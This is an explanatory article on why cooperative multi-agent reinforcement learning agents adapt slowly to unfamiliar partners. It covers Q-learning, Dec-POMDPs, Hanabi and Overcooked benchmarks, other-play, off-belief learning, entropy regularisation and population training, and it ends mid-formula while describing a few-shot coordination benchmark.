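# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning needs thousands of episodes to adapt to a new cooperative partner

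## What does it mean for a trained agent to adapt to a new partner?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more programs, called agents, learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. In the cooperative form, every agent receives the same reward. Researchers usually train the whole team together, and such a team can become very good. But one of its agents may later have to work with an outsider, such as a person or a program from another laboratory. The outsider may be just as competent but do things differently, so the agent has to adjust. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured this adjustment in the card game Hanabi and found that no leading method adapted well in fewer than thousands of games.

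### Learning from a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from being shown the right action. It observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and then repeats the process. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights so that the actions it selects bring more reward. An episode is one complete play of the task, such as a card game from the deal to the final score. The agent tries to maximise its return, the total reward over an episode, sometimes with later rewards given less weight.

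Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. Methods based on Q-learning handle the delay with a value function: an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays well from then on. The agent corrects this estimate a little after each move. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard correction as

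$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next situation, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose the agent valued a move at 10, and the move earns 1 point and leads to a position whose best action has an estimated value of 13. With no discount (γ = 1), the term in brackets is 1 + 13 − 10 = 4, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from 10 to 10.4. In this basic form, the result of a game spreads back to the estimates for earlier moves one correction at a time, over many episodes.

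In a shared task, the value of an action depends on what the partner does next. For example, a hint earns a point only if the partner reads it correctly. The value estimates an agent learns with one partner therefore reflect that partner's habits as much as the game.

### What each agent can see

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state that no agent sees in full. At each step every agent receives its own partial observation and chooses an action by itself. The combined actions move the world to a new state, and the team receives one reward. In a turn-taking game, the waiting player's only action is to do nothing. For a team of two, one line of notation sums up the model:

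$$M = (S,\; A_1, A_2,\; T,\; R,\; \Omega_1, \Omega_2,\; O,\; H,\; \gamma)$$

The symbols stand for, in order, the states, the two agents' actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the shared reward, the two agents' possible observations, the probabilities of those observations, the number of steps, and the discount factor.

A policy in this model takes as input the agent's action-observation history, which is everything the agent has seen and done since the episode began. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) explains that the latest observation generally carries less information about future rewards than the whole history does. Amato adds that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. The history also matters with an unfamiliar partner because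 the learner can't observe the partner's way of playing directly and has to infer it from the partner's past moves and the circumstances of each.

However, no agent can visit every possible history. Even with only two possible observations at each of 33 turns, there are more than eight billion histories, so a neural network has to generalise from the few it encounters.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

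Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed as a test for cooperative agents. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card in a stack, for a maximum of 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own.

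On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, names one colour or one rank, and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card joins the stack for its colour if it is the next one in order; otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn. A team that loses all three lives scores zero, regardless of how many cards it has stacked. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) counts 20 possible actions per turn in the two-player game: five cards to play, five cards to discard, five colours to hint and five ranks to hint.

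Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore give hints that convey more than their literal content. Anyone who thinks about a partner's motives can infer some of this extra meaning. If a partner uses a scarce token to point at a single red card, that card is probably worth playing. Bard and colleagues note that human beginners draw this inference in their first game.

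Other meanings rest on a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if both partners share it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites a pair of trained Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Such an agent might hint "red" to a stranger whose second and fourth cards are red and whose newest card is a playable blue 1. The agent's training partner would play the blue 1, but the stranger would look at the two red cards and might play one of them, possibly losing a life. The rules do not favour red and yellow over blue and white for this purpose, so even a stranger who was very good at Hanabi could not work out the code in advance.

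Some researchers count experience in games and others in single moves, so comparing their results requires knowing how long a game lasts. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, released 1,858 two-player games between people, which lasted 65.45 moves on average, with a median of 66 and a range from 52 to 76. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, found nearly the same average, 64.1, for trained agents in a simplified version where players see their own cards. They also proved that no game can exceed 89 moves and no perfect game can exceed 71. Sixty-five moves is therefore a reasonable estimate for a competent pair, with each player making about half of them. At that length, a thousand games is roughly 65,000 moves, and a million moves is roughly 15,000 games. The conversion is less accurate for partners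 who misunderstand each other, because three early mistakes end a game long before the deck runs out.

The other common test is Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game about two cooks in a small kitchen. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. Each player can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues scored agents over 400 time steps in each of five kitchen layouts. Both players see the whole kitchen, so they don't need to signal hidden information, but they do have to settle who fetches, who serves and who gives way in a narrow passage. Partners can also prefer different soups. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), which uses a version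 with tomatoes, gives an example in which a trained agent ignored its partner's evident plan for tomato soup and added onions, producing soups that earned nothing.

### Four demands on a cooperative agent

When researchers report that an agent cooperates well, they may mean any of four things, and an agent can do one perfectly while failing at the next. A toy game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes the differences easy to calculate. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. The team is paid only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no names or positions that the players could have agreed on beforehand.

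The easiest requirement for an agent is to play well with copies of itself. In self-play, a single training process controls both players, so it can settle on any one of the nine better levers and score a perfect 1.0 from then on. A high self-play score shows that the agents have found a good joint policy, but not how many other good ones exist.

The next sense of adapting is playing well with an agent from another run of the same method. Researchers measure this with same-method cross-play, in which they train two teams separately, take one player from each, and score the mixed pair. In the lever game, two self-play agents each settle on one of nine equivalent levers, so they match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a less abstract case, in which robots learn to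 avoid collisions by swerving. The robots in each training run settle on left or right by chance, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

The goal of zero-shot coordination is to cooperate well with an independently trained partner in their first episode together. Hu and colleagues posed it as a problem for designers who can agree on a training method but not on the policies it produces. In the lever game, their answer is to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out and two designers who reason alike will both choose it.

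That answer assumes that the partner's designer had the same problem in mind, but a stranger may come from anywhere. Ad hoc teamwork requires an agent to cooperate with previously unknown teammates of any origin. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises it by three assumptions: the learner has had no chance to agree anything with its teammates, it cannot change how they work, and all of them share a common objective. Here the 0.9 lever is a bad choice if the stranger comes from self-play, because a self-play agent never pulls it and the pair scores zero. According to Treutlein and colleagues, an agent trained for such partners would choose at random among the other nine levers and score 0.11 on average. Different-method cross-play tests for ad hoc teamwork by pairing agents from different algorithms. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar,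 Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) describes the same-method test as an easy substitute for playing with completely different agents or with people. The lever game supports this description, because pulling the 0.9 lever succeeds with partners trained by the same method but fails with self-play agents.

Researchers use the terms "zero-shot coordination" and "ad hoc teamwork" inconsistently. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork. Hu and colleagues separate the two because ad hoc teamwork normally lets the agent learn about its teammates as they interact, whereas a zero-shot agent has no time to update its policy. Dizdarević and colleagues distinguish them by whether the partner was trained with the same algorithm as the agent. A published "zero-shot" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which partners the agent was tested with.

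Adapting to a new partner means coming to play well with a stranger after some games together. Nekoei and colleagues call it few-shot coordination when the improvement comes within a handful of episodes. This is trivial in the lever game if the stranger always pulls the same lever. A learner that can see which lever the stranger pulls matches it in the second episode. A learner that sees only the reward can try the levers one after another and will miss at most nine times. A Hanabi partner's policy, by contrast, covers an astronomical number of situations, and a single game visits only about 65 of them. Even so, when Bard and colleagues set the Hanabi challenge, they described ad hoc play as learning to play with unknown partners in "only a few games of interaction", and recommended letting the agent watch ten games between its future teammates before joining them.

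### A frozen partner makes it a single-agent problem

Nekoei and colleagues froze the partner in their benchmark, so its network weights stay the same through all the games in which the learner adapts. This removes a standard difficulty of multi-agent learning that might otherwise explain slow adaptation. When two agents learn at the same time, each keeps changing the conditions under which the other learns, so a response that worked earlier may stop working.

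Freezing the partner changes the learner's problem into an ordinary one with a single agent. Write m for the contents of the partner's memory, which is to say whatever it retains of its own history in the current game. Its policy π₂ assigns fixed probabilities to its actions given m. One can then treat the pair (s, m) as the state of an enlarged world in which only the learner acts:

$$\Pr(s', m' \mid s, m, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid m)\; T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\; \Pr(m' \mid m, a_1, a_2, s')$$

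The sum runs over the partner's possible actions a₂. The first factor is the probability that the partner takes that action, the second is the probability that the world then moves to s′, and the third is the probability that the partner's memory becomes m′ given what it has done and seen. None of the three changes from one episode to the next, so the partner is effectively part of the environment, random but with fixed probabilities. This leaves a partially observable decision problem for one agent (a POMDP), and its solution is the best response, the policy that scores highest with this particular partner.

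Oliehoek and colleagues use this construction for a very general class of multi-agent problems, and *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) applies it to one agent after another to solve for a whole team. Carroll and colleagues put it into practice in Overcooked. They treated the choices of a fixed model of a human player as part of the game's dynamics and trained their agent with a standard single-agent algorithm.

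A partner with frozen weights can still react to the learner. Dizdarević and colleagues stress that the actions of the human-like Hanabi partners they built depend on the history of the game, so an unexpected move by the learner changes what the partner does afterwards. The reduction allows for this because m records the history. The rule that maps history to action stays constant, and it starts each new game with no history.

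The reduction also rules out a changing partner as the reason the learners needed thousands of games. During adaptation, every learner in the benchmark of Nekoei and colleagues updated its weights by independent Q-learning (IQL), in which an agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. This treatment is only an approximation when both agents are learning, because the partner's behavior changes, but it is exactly correct when the partner is frozen.

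A single-agent problem can still be hard. Amato notes that the worst-case effort of finding an optimal solution grows roughly doubly exponentially for a Dec-POMDP and roughly exponentially for a POMDP. Freezing the partner turns the learner's Dec-POMDP into a POMDP if the partner's memory has a compact description, as a neural network's does, but finding an optimal solution is still intractable at any realistic size. Q-learning's estimates have been proven to converge, but the proof covers only tables of values in fully observable problems, given enough exploration and a shrinking learning rate, and it does not show that convergence is quick. Freezing the partner also leaves all of the adjusting to the learner. A human partner who noticed the confusion over "red" might drop the code and hint more plainly, whereas a frozen partner will keep using it however many games they play.

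## Why do agents that excel with their training partners fail with strangers, and how far does better training help?

The better a learner and a frozen partner play together in their first game, the less the learner has to adapt. Most research on unfamiliar partners tries to improve that first game by changing how agents train beforehand. In Hanabi, these methods have almost solved the problem for partners trained by the same method, but they help much less with other partners.

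### How self-play settles on a private code

In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, pulling a lever is worth its payoff multiplied by the chance that the other player pulls it too. Two untrained players choose at random, so each of the nine levers that pay 1.0 is worth about 0.10, and the tenth, which pays 0.9, is worth 0.09. If one player happens to slightly favour one of the nine, that lever becomes slightly more valuable to the other player, who learns to pull it more often, which raises its value to the first player. This continues until both players pull it every time and score 1.0.

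In another training run, chance may favour a different lever, which is why players from separate runs match only one time in nine.

The same thing happens in Hanabi on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method at the time. They trained each of four network designs three times, with different random seeds. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

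### Other-play: practising with a relabelled copy

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, is to train the agent with a copy of itself that uses shuffled labels. Its goal is the highest average score over every possible shuffle:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))$$

Here J is the expected score of a pair, Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, and |Φ| is the size of that set. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. For each episode, the training program draws one symmetry φ at random and applies it to the partner's policy.

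In the lever game, any shuffle of the nine full-value levers is a symmetry. The tenth lever pays a different amount, so it can't trade places with the others. Suppose an agent pulls the tenth lever with probability q and divides its remaining pulls among the other nine in any way it likes. Its average score with a shuffled copy is

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 at q = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at q = 1, so the best policy is to pull the tenth lever every time.

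In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. Each training game randomly shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a hint one player gives as "red" may reach the other as "green". A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then fails in most games, and the agents stop using it. Ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2, so hints about rank arrive unchanged.

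Adding other-play to SAD raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Hu and colleagues also tried an auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. Adding only this task to SAD raised cross-play to 17.65, and adding both raised it to 22.07.

Shuffling doesn't eliminate every arbitrary code. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Because this code treats every colour alike, permuting the colours doesn't change it, but a stranger would have no reason to guess it. The smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while larger networks found a wider variety of strategies and did worse in cross-play.

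Hu and colleagues prove that if an agent's designer and the stranger's designer both use other-play with the same list of symmetries, neither can gain by switching to a different training method. The two designers will still write different code, however. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of other-play with different technical details and discarding the 11 that played poorly even with themselves. In Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, agents from different versions scored nearly as well together (4.85 on average) as agents from the same version (4.89). One team wrote all the versions, so the test probably understates how much real companies' code would differ.

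Other-play also needs a list of the symmetries, which it can't discover itself. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a way to learn relabellings that preserve the scores of good self-play policies, and averaging over them improved cross-play in Hanabi. The learned symmetries are approximate, and the search may miss some.

### Off-belief learning: starting from the literal meaning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes what an agent infers from its partner's past moves. As Nekoei and colleagues summarise it, the agent learns as if a fixed random policy had chosen all earlier moves and the policy in training would choose all later ones.

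A small guessing game from the same paper, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), shows the effect. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can signal "on" or "off" without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or stop the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stops for 1 point.

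Self-play agents learn to use the free signal. In some runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog, and either code earns the full 10 points. If Alice and Bob come from runs with opposite codes, Bob is wrong every time and the pair scores −10.

Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the signal as if Alice had sent it at random, with some probability ε that is the same for both pets. His belief after seeing "on" is

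$$\Pr(\text{cat} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\varepsilon}{\tfrac12\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon} = \frac12$$

A guess then earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 points on average, less than the 1 point for stopping, so Bob learns to stop whenever he sees a signal. If Alice shows him the pet, he knows the answer whatever her reasons were, and the pair earns 10 − 3 = 7 points. Alice learns that signalling earns 1 point and showing earns 7, so she shows the pet. Every run arrives at this solution, which earns 3 points fewer than a private code would.

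Designers then repeat the procedure, each time replacing the random policy with the policy they have just trained. In Hanabi, a first-level agent treats a hint of "red" only as information about colour. But it has reason to give hints its partner can use, so a second-level agent can infer that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Further levels build richer conventions, and separate runs reach nearly the same ones because they all start from the same random policy and follow the same steps. Forkel and colleagues list scores of 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play for the original fourth-level agents. Their own sixth-level version scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play.

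Off-belief training helps with a stranger only if the stranger also built its conventions up from literal meanings. People do some of this when they infer that a hinted card must be useful. But if an agent uses "red" to point at a card that isn't red, a partner trained off-belief will misread the hint.

### A simpler route: more randomness during training

Forkel and colleagues got even better Hanabi scores by changing one setting of an ordinary method. In independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), each agent adjusts its own action probabilities directly, in small steps, towards actions that brought more reward. Programmers usually add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Raising the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. Self-play scores barely changed,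 because after training the agent always takes its most probable action.

The bonus weakens the feedback loop that produces private codes. When one option gains a small accidental lead, the bonus pulls the probabilities back towards equality before the lead can grow. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, idealised training converges to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes that policies are stored as tables and trained with exact gradients, so the support for neural networks comes from experiments.

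| Training method, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Same-method cross-play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | Hu and colleagues |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | Hu and colleagues |
| Off-belief learning, original level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | Forkel and colleagues |
| IPPO, entropy weight 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
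| IPPO, entropy weight 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Hu and colleagues paired agents with different network designs, which is a harder test than pairing four runs of one design, as Forkel and colleagues did for IPPO. Even so, a cross-play score of 24.45 leaves almost no room for improvement between partners of this kind.

The recipe fails in games where the safe choice is worthwhile only if the partner is reliable. If showing the pet loses 8 points instead of 3, the best policy that avoids a private code still shows it, for a total of 2. With a large entropy bonus, Bob guesses too erratically during training for showing the pet to be worth the lost points, so Alice learns to stop the game for 1 point. By the same reasoning, the recipe also fails in the lever game. While both players are close to random, a full-value lever is worth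 about 0.10 and the odd lever 0.09, so training never makes the odd lever the most probable choice. Once the agents stop acting randomly, each run again settles on one of the nine equal levers.

Compatibility also depends on the partner's training settings. In Hanabi, agents trained with different entropy weights played almost perfectly together only when both weights were high and close to each other.

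### Practising with many partners

All of these methods are meant to make separate runs converge on one convention. Population training instead prepares an agent for several conventions by training it with partners that behave differently from one another. In fictitious co-play, the partners are self-play agents from separate runs, plus copies of those agents saved earlier in training to stand in for less skilled players.

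Maximum-entropy population training (MEP) rewards the partners for differing from one another. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give its objective as

$$J_{\text{MEP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\, H(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

where r is the task reward, π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, H is its entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. If every partner turns left at a counter, the average policy is certain to turn left and H is 0. If half turn left and half turn right, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. Partners can also earn the bonus by each acting at random, which adds variety without adding any strategy worth learning about.

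*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the source of the tomato-soup example, introduces hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which creates partners with preferences. The designer lists events that can occur in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and gives each partner random weights on them. The partner maximises this private reward while its teammate maximises the real one. The final agent trains with a varied selection of these partners. It should therefore have trained with a partner that strongly prefers tomatoes, provided that the designer's list included events involving them.

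Training with a population of partners helps to the extent that the stranger resembles one of them. Kang and colleagues compared several methods in Overcooked's Coordination Ring kitchen, where ordinary IPPO agents scored 287 with their own partners and 41 with agents from other runs. Of the population methods, fictitious co-play scored 159 with its own partners and 166 with strangers, and MEP scored 142 and 143. The population-trained agents scored about 3.5 to 4 times as high as IPPO with strangers, but only about half as high with their own partners.

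In Multi-Destination Spread, four agents start in the centre of a small grid and earn the most when each stands on a different goal. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign agents to goals. Fictitious co-play's score fell from 987 in self-play to 236 in cross-play, and MEP's fell from 960 to 128. Small training populations may explain much of the drop. Kang and colleagues trained fictitious co-play with partners from ten runs. If each run settled on an assignment at random, ten runs would cover about eight of the 24 on average. The MEP population had only four members.

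A method called state blocking creates variety among practice partners without first training a separate population. At each round of training, the program picks one or more situations from earlier play and penalises a practice partner for getting close to them. In a cooking game, for example, if the blocked situation is standing in the lower corridor, the partner learns to carry its onions through the upper one. The main agent trains for the ordinary reward, half the time with a copy of itself and half with a penalised partner, and receives no information about what is blocked. The program gradually stops blocking situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, because partners that avoid them are useless.

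In Multi-Destination Spread, state blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. In Coordination Ring, it scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play. It also had the highest average score with partners trained by other methods. In a study with 40 people, it had the highest score in all five Overcooked kitchens.

These results are strong, but Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen while running their IPPO baseline with an entropy weight of 0.01. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked can keep improving up to a weight of 0.50, so IPPO can probably score well above the baseline's 41. Both tasks are also fully visible, so an agent can watch where the others are heading and take the goal they leave free, which is much easier than decoding a hint in Hanabi.

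### Success with one method rarely carries over to others

Nekoei and colleagues built a pool of Hanabi agents with many network designs. The pool included other-play agents, off-belief agents, and self-play agents trained by IQL or by value decomposition networks (VDN), which learn a team value as the sum of the individual agents' values. The off-belief agents played well with one another but poorly with the IQL and VDN agents. Their explanation is that the policies that score highest in self-play have little in common with those suited to coordinating with strangers. They conclude that it may be unreasonable to expect one algorithm to play well with every expert partner.

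An earlier test with people by Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but 9.15 with people, even though the scoring let players keep their points after losing all three lives. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people. The gap between the two methods was small when agents played with others trained the same way but large with people, and even the other-play agent scored far below its usual level.

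R3D2, the agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, has gone furthest in playing with partners trained by other methods. Sudhakar and colleagues trained it by plain self-play but changed how it represents the game. Hanabi programs normally encode a position as a long string of bits, with a fixed meaning for each bit, and the network has a separate output for each possible action. R3D2 instead reads a text description that lists the remaining lives and hint tokens, the stacks, the partner's cards, what the player knows about its own cards, and the hints given. The actions are also short texts, such as "reveal blue" followed by the number of the player who gets the hint. A small pretrained language model, TinyBERT, converts the description and each action into vectors, a recurrent layer keeps track of earlier turns, and the network combines the results to estimate Q for each action.

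With this change alone, R3D2's same-method cross-play was about as good as its self-play. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this to the way text handles symmetry. In the bit encoding, a red hint and a blue hint have different inputs and outputs, each with its own weights, so a run can easily attach a special meaning to only one of them. In text, swapping red and blue in a position changes only a few words of its description, and the same weights evaluate "reveal red" and "reveal blue". Most of what the network learns about one colour therefore applies to the others.

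This interpretation is plausible but incomplete, since a network that can read the word "red" could still learn a code that depends on it. The researchers also trained a version that read the text but kept a fixed set of outputs for its actions. It consistently scored lower than R3D2 in cross-play, so text input was not enough without text actions.

R3D2 also did better than the other methods with unfamiliar kinds of partner. Off-belief agents scored higher with R3D2 than with any other method. To find out whether R3D2 or the off-belief agents were responsible, Sudhakar and colleagues paired each with IQL agents, the least flexible in the test. R3D2 scored higher than the off-belief agents did with both IQL and other-play partners. A version of R3D2 trained on games with two to five players seemed to do even better with agents trained by other methods, possibly because it had seen more varied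 play.

The comparison used three runs per method. The other-play agents did worse than expected with one another and surprisingly well with IQL agents, which suggests that some of them had not learned to use the colour symmetries. R3D2's lead over other-play may therefore be partly due to weak other-play agents. Its advantage over off-belief learning is harder to dismiss, because the comparison used the original researchers' own off-belief agents.

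### Some failures come from unfamiliar situations

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that poor cross-play in Overcooked arises mainly because the stranger's habits lead the agent into situations it never saw in training, rather than because two conventions clash.

They illustrate this with a variant of the pet game. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of a row of numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb means one pet and an even-numbered bulb means the other. Bob can always work out the answer from the bulb, so the players don't need to agree on a code beforehand. Self-play pairs succeeded together but failed with partners from other training runs, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random was right with every partner.

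To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play and repeatedly recorded games between them. They saved every tenth situation and started further self-play from the saved situations. This let the agents practise situations that arise when playing with strangers, while still training only with themselves.

| Overcooked kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | With added starting points: self-play / cross-play |
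|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

The total gap between self-play and cross-play across these three kitchens fell from 283 points to 123. The other two standard kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. The drop supports the claim that unfamiliar situations cause much of the problem, but substantial gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain. The saved situations also came from games among the same ten agents that the researchers later tested together, so an outsider might still create situations that none of the ten had met.

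Gessler and colleagues then designed new kitchens, called OvercookedV2, in which broader experience is not enough. Each cook sees only the area nearby, and only one can see which recipe the customer wants. In one simple kitchen, that cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, but pressing it incurs a penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty with a private code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers. Adding starting points raised the score with strangers only to −17, and other-play raised it only to 4. Fictitious co-play reached 46 with strangers but scored only 64 in self-play.

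An agent that fails because a situation is unfamiliar can improve by practising in more situations, without learning anything about its new partner, but one that fails because it relies on a private code has to learn what the new partner means. Both problems can occur at once in Hanabi, since a stranger's hint may be one that the agent's old partner would never have given and may also carry a different meaning.

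LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, report a case in which ordinary training, with IPPO, seemed to be enough for agents to work with a stranger. In their task, HeMAC, observer agents find moving targets and drone agents chase them. They compared IPPO with a method that rotates the agents' teammates among three learning algorithms during training, then tested each by replacing one member of the team with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm. IPPO averaged 129 points with the newcomer and 125 without it.

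However, the results are too noisy to show that IPPO matches training with varied teammates. The rotating method averaged 175 points with the newcomer, 35 per cent more than IPPO. LeRoy and Kolb found no statistically significant difference because the standard deviations were 154 and 180, larger than the averages. With that much variation, a test can easily miss a real advantage. They also tried only one new kind of teammate.

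LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO agents avoid private codes because their teammates keep changing as they learn. But changing teammates can't protect agents in general, since IPPO teammates also change during training in Overcooked, where Kang and colleagues saw scores fall from 287 to 41. A likelier explanation is that agents in HeMAC have little to agree on, because an observer that finds a target helps any nearby drone without either needing a code.

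### Why no preparation covers every convention

Suppose n conventions work equally well, a mismatch earns nothing, and a stranger is equally likely to use any of them. An agent that must act before observing its partner will match 1/n of the time, however it was trained. In the lever game, hedging between two kinds of partner halves the score with each. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever half the time averages 0.45 with a partner trained by other-play and 0.06 with one trained by self-play.

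Removing arbitrary conventions doesn't solve this problem if no sensible convention remains. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) tested agents in a game where two players try to pick the same card out of five, and no card stands out the way the 0.9 lever does. Agents trained with other-play matched only one time in five, the chance rate, even with their own partners. High-entropy IPPO was no better than chance in cross-play at any setting tested. When the researchers let each agent see which card its partner's network was attending to, and trained it to respond, agents from separate runs matched 82 per cent of the time.

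Some of the OvercookedV2 kitchens pose the same difficulty with more steps. The cook who knows the recipe has no button to reveal it, so the other cook has to work out a code during the episode from whether deliveries succeed. Gessler and colleagues designed these kitchens so that no fixed way of signalling works with every partner. A policy could succeed by changing its behaviour in response to the results, but none of the four training methods they used produced agents that did this well. In the larger kitchen of this type, self-play agents scored 194 with their training partners, but no method averaged more than 23 in cross-play.

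Hanabi has five colours, so there are ten ways to choose two of them to mean "your newest card is playable", and the same two could just as well refer to the oldest card. Practice with a varied population can teach an agent that such codes exist, but not which one a particular stranger uses. The agent has to work that out from the partner's moves, because it can't see what the partner's network is attending to.

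## How many episodes does adaptation take when it is measured?

To measure how many games an agent needs to work out a partner's code from the partner's moves, the simplest method is to let the agent keep learning with one frozen partner and record its score over successive games. Nekoei and colleagues did this for several leading Hanabi methods in a study they presented in August 2023, and the claim that adaptation takes thousands of games comes from their results.

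### The few-shot coordination benchmark

The researchers drew the learners and their partners from their pool of Hanabi agents trained with five methods: IQL, VDN, IQL with other-play, VDN with other-play, and off-belief learning. The 16 network designs in the pool differed in the type, number and width of their layers. For each method, the researchers picked one agent at random to be the learner.

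Nekoei and colleagues then continued training each of the five learners with one frozen partner at a time, updating its weights by IQL with the settings from its original training. They used IQL even for the learners originally trained by VDN or off-belief learning. The benchmark therefore compares five starting points for the same adaptation method. If the off-belief learner improves slowly, that means a network trained by off-belief learning improves slowly when updated by IQL.

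The score in a single Hanabi game depends heavily on the deal, so the researchers averaged scores over 1,000 independent games for each estimate, then averaged those estimates over five partners.

They required every partner to be strong, meaning that it scored well with copies of itself or with others trained the same way. They also wanted the partners in a set to play differently from one another, and measured this with a diversity score:

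$$D = 1 - \frac{\bar{C}}{25}, \qquad \bar{C} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij}$$

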